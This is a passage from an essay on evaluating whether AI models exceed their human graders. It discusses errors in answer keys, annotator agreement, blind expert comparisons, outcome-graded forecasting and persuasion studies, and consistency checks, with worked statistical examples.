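| Matches on the 90 questions with a correct key | 90 | 86 |
| Matches on the 10 questions with a wrong key | 0 | 8 |
| Score | 90 | 94 |
| Answers that are really correct | 100 | 88 |

The expert seems to beat the model by 4 points but gives 12 fewer correct answers. For anyone who takes the test,

score = correct answers − correct answers the key rejects + wrong answers the key accepts

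For the expert, this is 88 − 2 + 8 = 94. The last term is larger for people who learned the same mistakes as the key's writers.

Nobody can score above 90 on this test without repeating some of the key's errors, and scoring 97 requires repeating at least 7. Near the top of the scale, a higher score can therefore mean a worse model, such as one that has memorized the key or always gives the answer most experts would give.

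*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) takes a more hopeful view, treating accuracy measured against pooled human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. This holds if the model's errors are independent of the key's. Suppose each question has two options, the model is right with probability p, and the key is right with probability q. They match when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured score is

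A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and the true accuracy exceeds it by

p − A = (1 − q)(2p − 1)

This difference is never negative for a model that does at least as well as guessing. With a key that is 90% correct, a model that is right 98% of the time scores only 88.4%. But the difference can be negative for a test-taker who shares the key's errors, like the expert who scores 94 with 88 correct answers. A model that imitates experts is likely to share some of those errors.

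### Errors in real answer keys

Ten errors in a hundred is not a pessimistic assumption. Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists audit six physics tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). Of 308 apparent model errors, the physicists attributed 194 to a faulty question or solution, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. In one grading error, a program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6·P/18.

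After the corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The physicists audited only questions on which the model had failed every attempt in a separate run, so nobody looked for faulty questions among those it had apparently answered correctly. They removed 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. The score rose because the test became shorter, while the average number of accepted answers barely changed, from about 96 out of 202 to 91 out of 116. Ansari and colleagues add that the model had often solved the removed questions despite the faulty answer key.

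Two of the other tests provide stronger evidence. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed only one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, they worked out their own solutions to 56 of the 70 problems. Before they repaired any questions, the model scored 82.6% on these 56, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. The choice of problems cannot explain the gap, because even if every answer accepted in the published results had been to one of these 56 problems, the score on them would have been only about 40%.

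Ansari and colleagues cite an audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong. Some of the shared errors that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues counted on that exam may therefore have been correct answers.

### Agreement between annotators is not a ceiling

A model can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other, although many researchers treat that rate as the maximum. Suppose each annotator, independently, calls a certain comment hostile 70% of the time. Two annotators then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a model that always calls it hostile agrees with each of them 70% of the time.

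Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this in simulations. Each case was a random number x from a bell-shaped distribution, and two simulated annotators each labelled it "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training cases, and both labelled the same 100 test cases. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the combined training labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

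κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Two people who agree 75% of the time when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.5. On average, the annotators had a kappa of 0.16 with each other, and the classifier had about 0.35 with them.

Richie and colleagues then varied how consistent the annotators were, how far their standards differed, and how much they relied on information hidden from the classifier. In 26 of 27 settings, a classifier that always chose the likelier label agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. It failed only when the annotators were very consistent, had identical standards and relied heavily on the hidden information. Differences in the annotators' standards helped the classifier, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to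 each other. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that scored higher than the agreement between their annotators.

These results refute the supposed ceiling, but they show only that the classifier was more accurate than people about their labels. In the simulations, the annotators' own tendencies are the only correct answer. If both annotators had been too strict in the same way, the classifier would have learned to be too strict and still beaten their agreement rate. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) raises a related concern, that a classifier which outperforms a reasonable model of a human may only be learning noise in the dataset. A score above the annotators' agreement rate could therefore reflect real superiority, a shared bias that the model has copied, or overfitting.

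### Professionals who compare finished work

Experts can also compare two pieces of work without an answer key. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on tasks from many occupations, such as preparing a profit and loss statement for a music tour. Professionals in the relevant field judge whether a model's work or a human expert's is better, without being told which is which. In the results published in October 2025, they rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of seven models, as at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of cases.

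That model is now more than a year old, so the figure understates what current models can do. A figure of 50% would not mean equality, because ties count in the model's favour. If 10% of the comparisons were ties, a result of 47.6% would mean that the model won 37.6% and lost 52.4%. Each comparison also involves only one professional's work, so a model that won most of them would have beaten typical professionals, which is closer to Cunningham's weak standard than to his strong one.

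The blinding was imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who recognises a model may reward or punish it for reasons unrelated to the task. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, including document formatting, so some of its wins may owe more to presentation than to professional judgment.

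Professional graders are expensive, and some researchers now replace them with models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a small Google model to compare AI systems' work on the GDPval tasks with the experts' work. When three different models were tested as judges, any two gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. Even perfect agreement among the models would not show that professionals would have judged the same way, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

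HealthBench (Arora et al., OpenAI, 2025) uses more detailed grading. Doctors wrote a rubric for each health conversation in the benchmark, listing what a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each item. The researchers also asked doctors to improve the models' answers. The doctors could improve the answers of models from 2024, but not those of the newest models from spring 2025.

Asking doctors to improve a model's answer is a useful test because improving an answer is easier than writing one from nothing. If doctors cannot improve the model's answer, they probably could not have written a better one without it, at least in the time available. But the answers are scored with rubrics that doctors wrote, so an answer earns no points for something true and important that no doctor thought to list. Rubrics can also make doctors look worse than they are, because a doctor who gives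 only the two facts that matter most to a patient may lose points for leaving out six others.

### Trained readers and imitations of authors

Prose has no answer key, so blind comparison is the natural test. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages by models and by skilled human writers. They made 10,920 judgments of writing quality and of how well the passages captured an author's style.

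When the researchers prompted the models with only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, by a factor of six to eight in odds. General readers had no clear preference on style but preferred the quality of the models' writing. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on particular authors' books, the trained readers also preferred its passages to the human writers'.

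The trained readers agreed with one another more than the general readers did. Their kappa was 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 for general readers. If two options are equally popular, a kappa of 0.08 means that two readers agree 54% of the time. The general readers, hundreds of people with very different tastes, thus preferred model prose only slightly overall. The trained readers shared a standard, but they may have learned it in similar courses. Even if a literary standard can be right, their agreement is not evidence that their standard is right.

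The reversal after fine-tuning shows that the model was judged better than other people at imitating an author, which is what it was trained to do. It does not show transcendence, because the model's demonstrator was the author whose books it was trained on, not the other imitators. To show that the model had outperformed its demonstrator, the researchers would have had to compare its passages with the author's own, which are by definition the most faithful to the author's style.

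### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. The graders were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

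At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other discussion pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers had revised after discussion and held with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held preferences with a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. A stricter method, which uses only the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gives 83%.

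The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and most of the others were near the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among those near chance, although both were leading models on general tests of agents.

With so few pairs, these scores are imprecise. If n is the number of pairs and a the rate of agreement, the 95% margin of error is about

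1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n)

This gives a margin of ±10 percentage points for Fable 5, so its true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The human estimate, based on 85 pairs, has a margin of ±9 points. The difference of 17 points is probably real, but it could be as small as 4 or as large as 30. The actual uncertainty is greater because the pairs involve only 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs.

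The best of many models may also score well by luck. If 19 models all guessed independently on 92 pairs, the luckiest would score about 60% on average. The main evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess is that its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned more. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

### Why low agreement does not show who is wrong

If one proposal in each pair really is better, and the experts and the model make mistakes independently, the formula for matching an imperfect key applies here too. Very different situations then produce the same score.

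| Labels that are right | Model's choices that are right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 67% | 60% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% |

The rate at which the experts agree seems to rule out the last row. If each expert is right with probability q and their errors are independent, two experts agree q² + (1 − q)² of the time. They agree 77% of the time, so q would be about 87%. A perfect model would then match their labels 87% of the time, and a model that matches them 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time. By this calculation, the experts are much better judges than the model.

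But the calculation assumes that the researchers' errors are independent, which is doubtful for ten people recruited through two organisations in one small field. If they share a mistaken preference on 40 of every 100 pairs, perhaps because a certain kind of project is fashionable, their labels are right 60% of the time. They can still agree with each other 77% of the time, and a perfect model would score 60% against them. Even complete agreement among experts would not rule this out, because shared errors also produce agreement.

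Other evidence in *TASTE* does show that the models err. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, the models' stated preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points. No expert judgment about research could justify that shift. This is a simple consistency check, which can expose an error without an answer key.

Fable 5 also did poorly when both proposals answered the same question. It matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals were written for different questions, so its overall score of 60% implies that it matched only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs. On those, it tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told graders not to focus on that. A score far below chance means that a model detects a real difference between the proposals but ranks them in the opposite order from the labels. The model's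 choices were wrong under these instructions, but without them a reader could reasonably agree with the model.

The labels have weaknesses too. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The reader also noted that the models did little written reasoning and could not search the web. Discussions revealed that 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second look can settle, and another 9% because one did not know of relevant earlier work. Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, caused 23%, and experiments can settle these. Another 21% came from different views of what matters, which neither a second look nor an experiment can settle.

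### How re-examination changes the result

In physics, experts can settle a disagreement by checking the calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Each answer is a number or set of numbers that is hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and software tools, solved 49 of the problems.

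The initial count was lower because the researchers had marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they examined these cases and consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. In every such case, the model's answer agreed with the corrected solution. The one remaining failure was a problem that no model solved, and its solution relies on interpreting the terms of the question loosely.

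The physicists changed their minds because they could follow the calculations, so the correction does not depend on trusting the model. But re-examining only disagreements with the answer key can leave errors in place. In the example with 100 questions, the expert disagrees with the key on 6. If graders re-examine only those 6, they find 2 errors in the key, and the expert's score rises from 94 to 96, but they miss the 8 errors that the expert shares with the key. If they instead re-examine the 10 questions where the model disagrees with the key, they find all 10 errors. The model's score rises to 100, and the expert's falls to 88.

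A second test-taker who makes different errors is very useful for checking an answer key, and even for grading someone else. It would not help catch a mistake that the key, the model and the expert all share. Some of the physicists in *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

Nobody can check research taste by redoing a calculation. Chandra and colleagues have the impression that models asked to propose new physics problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, but they say they cannot quantify this. *TastyBench* uses the speed at which papers gather citations instead of experts' opinions, and finds that leading models are quite bad at predicting that speed. It says that this measure is probably flawed. Citations also come from other researchers, so a fashion in the field could influence them as much as it influences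 a panel of experts.

### Ratings of ideas before and after the work

A more direct way to test experts' ratings of research ideas is to carry out the research. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas for research on language models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 of those ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each. The researchers could change experimental details but not the central method, and wrote up the results in a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

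| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | AI ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Before the work, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but with 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, these differences could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more. Their overall score fell by 2.0 points, compared with 0.6 for the human ideas, and the drop was significantly larger on every measure.

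Here, the experts' first ratings were too favorable to the model, whereas the faulty answer key made it look worse than it was. Expert grading can therefore err in either direction. The first ratings also mostly correlated only weakly with the later scores, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to disappoint.

The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the ideas of current models. People spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each AI idea, which may explain part of the difference. However, reviewers judged the two groups equally faithful to the original ideas and their code equally good. The final scores are still experts' opinions, but these reviewers had seen the experimental results, whereas the first raters had to guess them.

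### A procedure for comparing a model with experts

These studies suggest how to design a comparison that could detect when a model is better than its graders. Researchers should first hide who produced each answer. GDPval showed that this takes more than deleting names, so they can also put all the answers into a common format and remove stylistic habits that do not affect the content. After the grading, they can ask the graders to guess the source of each answer. If the graders guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and the researchers should check whether the graders' verdicts correlate with their guesses.

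At least two experts should grade every item independently before discussing it. Each expert should also grade some items twice, since an expert who contradicts their own earlier judgment is not a reliable standard for a model. Discussion can then correct misreadings, but it can also spread the more persuasive person's mistake, so researchers should keep the scores from both before and after the discussion.

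Next, experts who did not do the original grading should re-examine the disagreements. They should see the arguments for both answers without knowing which is the model's. They should also record whether each dispute came from a slip, a question of fact or a difference in values, because only the first two can show that someone was wrong. A model may argue fluently for a false answer, so the experts need time to check the reasoning. They should also re-examine a random sample of cases where everyone agreed, and look for better answers that nobody gave.

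Finally, researchers should check some answers against actual outcomes. Suppose a model and a panel of doctors classify 1,000 scans as healthy or diseased and disagree on 60. Exactly one of them is right on each of those 60, so these scans alone determine which is more accurate. If follow-up shows that the model was right on 39 and the panel on 21, the model made 18 fewer errors. If they were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The model and the panel can also both be wrong on some of the other 940 scans. If follow-up on a random 100 of these finds 5 such errors, there are probably about 47 in total. The model would then be right on about 93% of all the scans and the panel on about 91%. Using the panel's diagnoses as the answer key would instead have given the panel a score of 100% and the model 94%.

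## Tests graded by outcomes or by consistency

Following patients can take years, but a test can also use outcomes that arrive sooner, or existing results that are hidden from the test-taker. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. Its test, BrainBench, uses 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Each appears in two versions, the original and one in which neuroscientists changed the results but kept the text coherent. The test-taker has to pick the original, so answers are graded against what the researchers found, not what experts expected.

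### Predicting the results of studies

The models did not have to write anything. The researchers computed each version's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 25%, the perplexity is 4. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

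Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and each beat the 63.4% average of 171 neuroscientists, who were mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty. Human accuracy was 66.2% on the fifth of answers for which participants rated their expertise on the item highest.

The models beat the average expert, and the experts who thought they knew the subject best, but they may not beat the experts' pooled answer. If all the items were equally hard and the experts' errors were independent, a majority vote of 11 experts would be right about 82% of the time, as often as the models. Real items differ in difficulty, so the true figure is probably lower. The models largely found the same items hard as each other (a correlation of 0.75), but these were mostly not the items that people found hard (0.15). Adding a model to a panel of experts should therefore help more than adding a second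 model to the first.

The result matters for imitation because scientists write their results sections after they have seen the data, so a model that imitates papers learns from outcomes as well as opinions. BrainBench is therefore close to a real case of what Cunningham imagined for astronomical records. Luo and colleagues also trained a small open model further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience articles, using only prediction, and its score rose.

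The models may have detected small mismatches between the altered result and the rest of the abstract instead of predicting the result. Language models are well suited to detecting such mismatches. The models did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so they used the background and methods, but they would also need that context to detect a mismatch. Asking for a prediction from the methods alone would separate the two explanations. The researchers checked for memorization and found no sign of it.

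In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text in reverse order did about as well on BrainBench as those trained on normal text, so doing well on the benchmark doesn't depend on reading a paper the way a scientist does.

### Predicting how training runs continue

Machine learning researchers often stop a training run early if its start looks unpromising. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They collected 682 real runs and showed 11 language models the first 20% of each, along with its settings, a description and excerpts of the code. The models had to predict eight later points on each run's training curve. A skill score of 0 means a forecast was no better than repeating the last value seen, and 1 means it was perfect. A score of 0.66, for example, means the typical error was 34% of the error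 from repeating the last value.

| Runs | Best language model | Best curve-fitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Sparsely logged runs by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth curves, then, a program can achieve most of the skill without information about the experiment. A separate experiment tested the use of that information more directly. The researchers trained 72 small models, some with a code change that took effect only after the part of the curve they showed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were told what the change was, and they correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run with the lower loss at the end of the visible curve was right 46% of the time.

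None of these comparisons includes human forecasters, so they do not show that the models are better than researchers. Fine-tuning on the recorded outcomes of logged runs raised the score of a model with only 2 billion parameters from 0.58 to 0.69 on pretraining runs and from 0.18 to 0.61 on fine-tuning runs, level with Claude Opus 5. On reinforcement learning runs, no model trained this way in the main tests did better than repeating the last value, and more training data made the results worse.

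### Forecasting against the best people

Forecasting tournaments have the strongest human opponents of any test here. The platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best human forecasters, the Pros, with a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots. In the table, 0 is a tie and a negative score means the Pros won. Most of the scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

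| Round | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the summer round, ten Pros faced a team of the ten best bots. The difference of 0.26 points per question is far too small to establish a winner (p = 0.935). But that p-value implies a margin of error of about ±6 points, so a moderate lead for either side could have gone undetected.

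The pooled answers of people and bots were about equally good, but the best individuals were still human. Four of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, though people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best.

AI forecasters have done better in the Metaculus Cup. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people came first and second in the spring 2026 cup and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August an AI led the summer cup and AI forecasters held five of the top ten places. Those standings were interim, and de Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts. He also calls such contests closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

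ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-value for the leading system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41.

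The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable each year. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams of them do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound because the July result concerns the median of separate forecasts, not what a team could produce by discussion.

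Good Judgment also asks how much the AI systems are forecasting rather than copying. On some questions, ForecastBench gives them the current price from a prediction market, which is a pooled human forecast. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, compared the entrants with the prices. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. One of Cassi's systems and the superforecaster median came closest to doing so.

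Metaculus points out in *AI forecasting in 2026* that people, including the Pros, also use language models. An AI system that ties with them has therefore matched people who can use the same kind of system.

### Persuasion measured by donations

Persuasion can be measured by how much money it raises, without relying on opinions about which arguments are good. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. A control group chatted about something non-political.

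The model raised 21.3 pence more per person than the control conversations, and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more. The 14.7 pence difference between them has a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. These figures compare the model with the average canvasser, and the canvassers may have been more used to speaking than typing.

The same researchers' experiments on political attitudes included stronger opponents, among them 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The models shifted people's attitudes by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale. Among 275 human persuaders, some measured both before and after coaching, the highest individual estimate was 9.9 points. Individual estimates are noisy, and the method pulls them towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three estimates were nominally above the AI's at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce about 16.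 So there is no good evidence that anyone in the study matched the models.

The AI's persuasive advantage over the debaters came from the volume of text it produced. An ordinary AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, leaving it as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

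Persuading people is also different from being right. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 to 1.9 points after a median of ten months among the people the researchers could reach again. After about four and a half months, the researchers found no effect on new donations.

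### Contradictions that expose errors

For many questions, the outcome comes too late to use for grading, or never comes. Reversing the order of two research proposals showed that models can contradict themselves. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions x₁, …, xₙ whose correct answers must satisfy some relation, whatever those answers are. If the model's answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) violate the relation, at least one is wrong.

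Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and in a separate conversation gives a 55% probability that they will not. The probabilities should add up to 100% because exactly one of these must happen, but they add up to 115%. The two errors therefore total at least 15 percentage points, so at least one forecast is off by 7.5 points or more.

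The contradiction also makes the forecasts less accurate. Taking 7.5 points off each gives 52.5% and 47.5%. The sum of the two Brier scores, where lower is better, then falls from 0.4625 to 0.4513 if women win a majority and from 0.5625 to 0.5513 if they don't. But one of the two forecasts gets worse, the 60% one if women win a majority and the 55% one if they don't, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be.

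Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2023 on 380 sets of questions. The table shows the share with a strong violation. For negation, a violation is strong if the probabilities given for an event and its negation add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
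| Forecasts of records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The method also works on systems that are clearly superhuman. The researchers gave the chess engine Leela Chess Zero pairs of positions that any beginner could see were equivalent. For example, making the only legal move can't change who is winning, and neither can rotating a board without pawns or castling. Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its two ratings differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of 200,000 rotated or mirrored boards and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move it recommended.

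Such failures get rarer as engines get stronger, but slowly. Eight times as much search reduced them by a factor of three to seven. A program that looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did.

Passing the consistency checks is much weaker evidence about a model's accuracy than failing them. A program that answers 50% to everything passes the tests for negation, rewording and Bayes' rule, though its forecasts contain no information. A model that has learned a shared misconception can also pass, as long as it rejects the true claim.

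A model can also be trained to pass a specific consistency check. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the improvement did not carry over to the other checks, and violations from rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

A later experiment separates consistency from accuracy more clearly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 still gave contradictory forecasts on related questions. They trained a small model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them. This removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A language model with no special training for the task removed every contradiction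 but made the forecasts 4% less accurate.

### What a win over experts says about imitation

Most of the winning systems above are built on models trained by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and many also search the web, reason at length or average several attempts. Their results reflect the combined effect of these methods.

The mathematical results of 2026 have the same limitation, because a correct proof establishes the ability but does not show which part of the training produced it. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymized solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and ProofCouncil, a program that organizes many calls to Astra, solved nine.

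Both systems used the same trained model, so the two-problem difference in their scores came from the harness and the extra computation, which raised the cost from $36 to $1,888. With only ten problems, the difference could be luck, though the previous batch also showed a difference of two problems.

In spring 2026, Metaculus ran many forecasting bots that used the same plain prompt with different models. *FutureEval Spring Results* ranked the best of them 18th among all the bots. The bots above it presumably owed much of their lead to research tools and to combining forecasts. Averaging alone can produce some of this kind of gain, since the average of ten runs of the GPT-5.1 forecaster that Yuan and colleagues used had a Brier score 6.6% better than a single run.

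To isolate the effect of imitation, researchers have to compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with later versions of the same model. In BrainBench's comparison, the base models did significantly better than the versions trained for conversation (p = 0.002). The ability to beat neuroscientists was therefore present after training on prediction alone, and later training weakened it. Luo and colleagues suspect that learning to converse interferes with scientific inference. It may instead distort only the probabilities that the test relies on, leaving the knowledge intact. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is of little use for judging the effects of the long reinforcement learning that current models go through.

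Reinforcement learning clearly adds something in forecasting. The forecasting company Mantic used it to train an open OpenAI model on questions with known outcomes, and the model's score on older Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. OpenAI had already trained the starting model with reinforcement learning, so the gain measures only the effect of additional training. The test also used past events, so later information could have leaked in. In mathematics, the sharpening experiments closed most of the gap between a base model and its reinforcement-trained version without using any rewards, which suggests that the base model already had much of the ability.

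A fuller test would give a panel of experts and several versions of one model the same questions. The versions would be the base model at low temperature, the model after fine-tuning on example answers, and the model after reinforcement learning, each with and without tools and long reasoning. DeepMind made part of this comparison by measuring AlphaStar before and after reinforcement learning. Suppose the best expert scored 70%, the base model 74% and the final system 90%. Imitation would then be enough to outperform the best expert, and the other 16 points would need another explanation. If the base model scored 60% instead, the final system's 90% would be no evidence that imitation can outperform an expert.

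A test can underestimate a base model, because the model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. A few worked examples in the prompt usually fix this, and BrainBench avoids the problem by comparing probabilities. The training text is a harder problem. Much of what people now put online was written by models trained with reinforcement learning, so a base model trained on the web of 2026 imitates those models as well as people. To find out what can be learned from human demonstrators alone, researchers would have to train a model on text from before chatbots were common and test it on questions whose answers came later.
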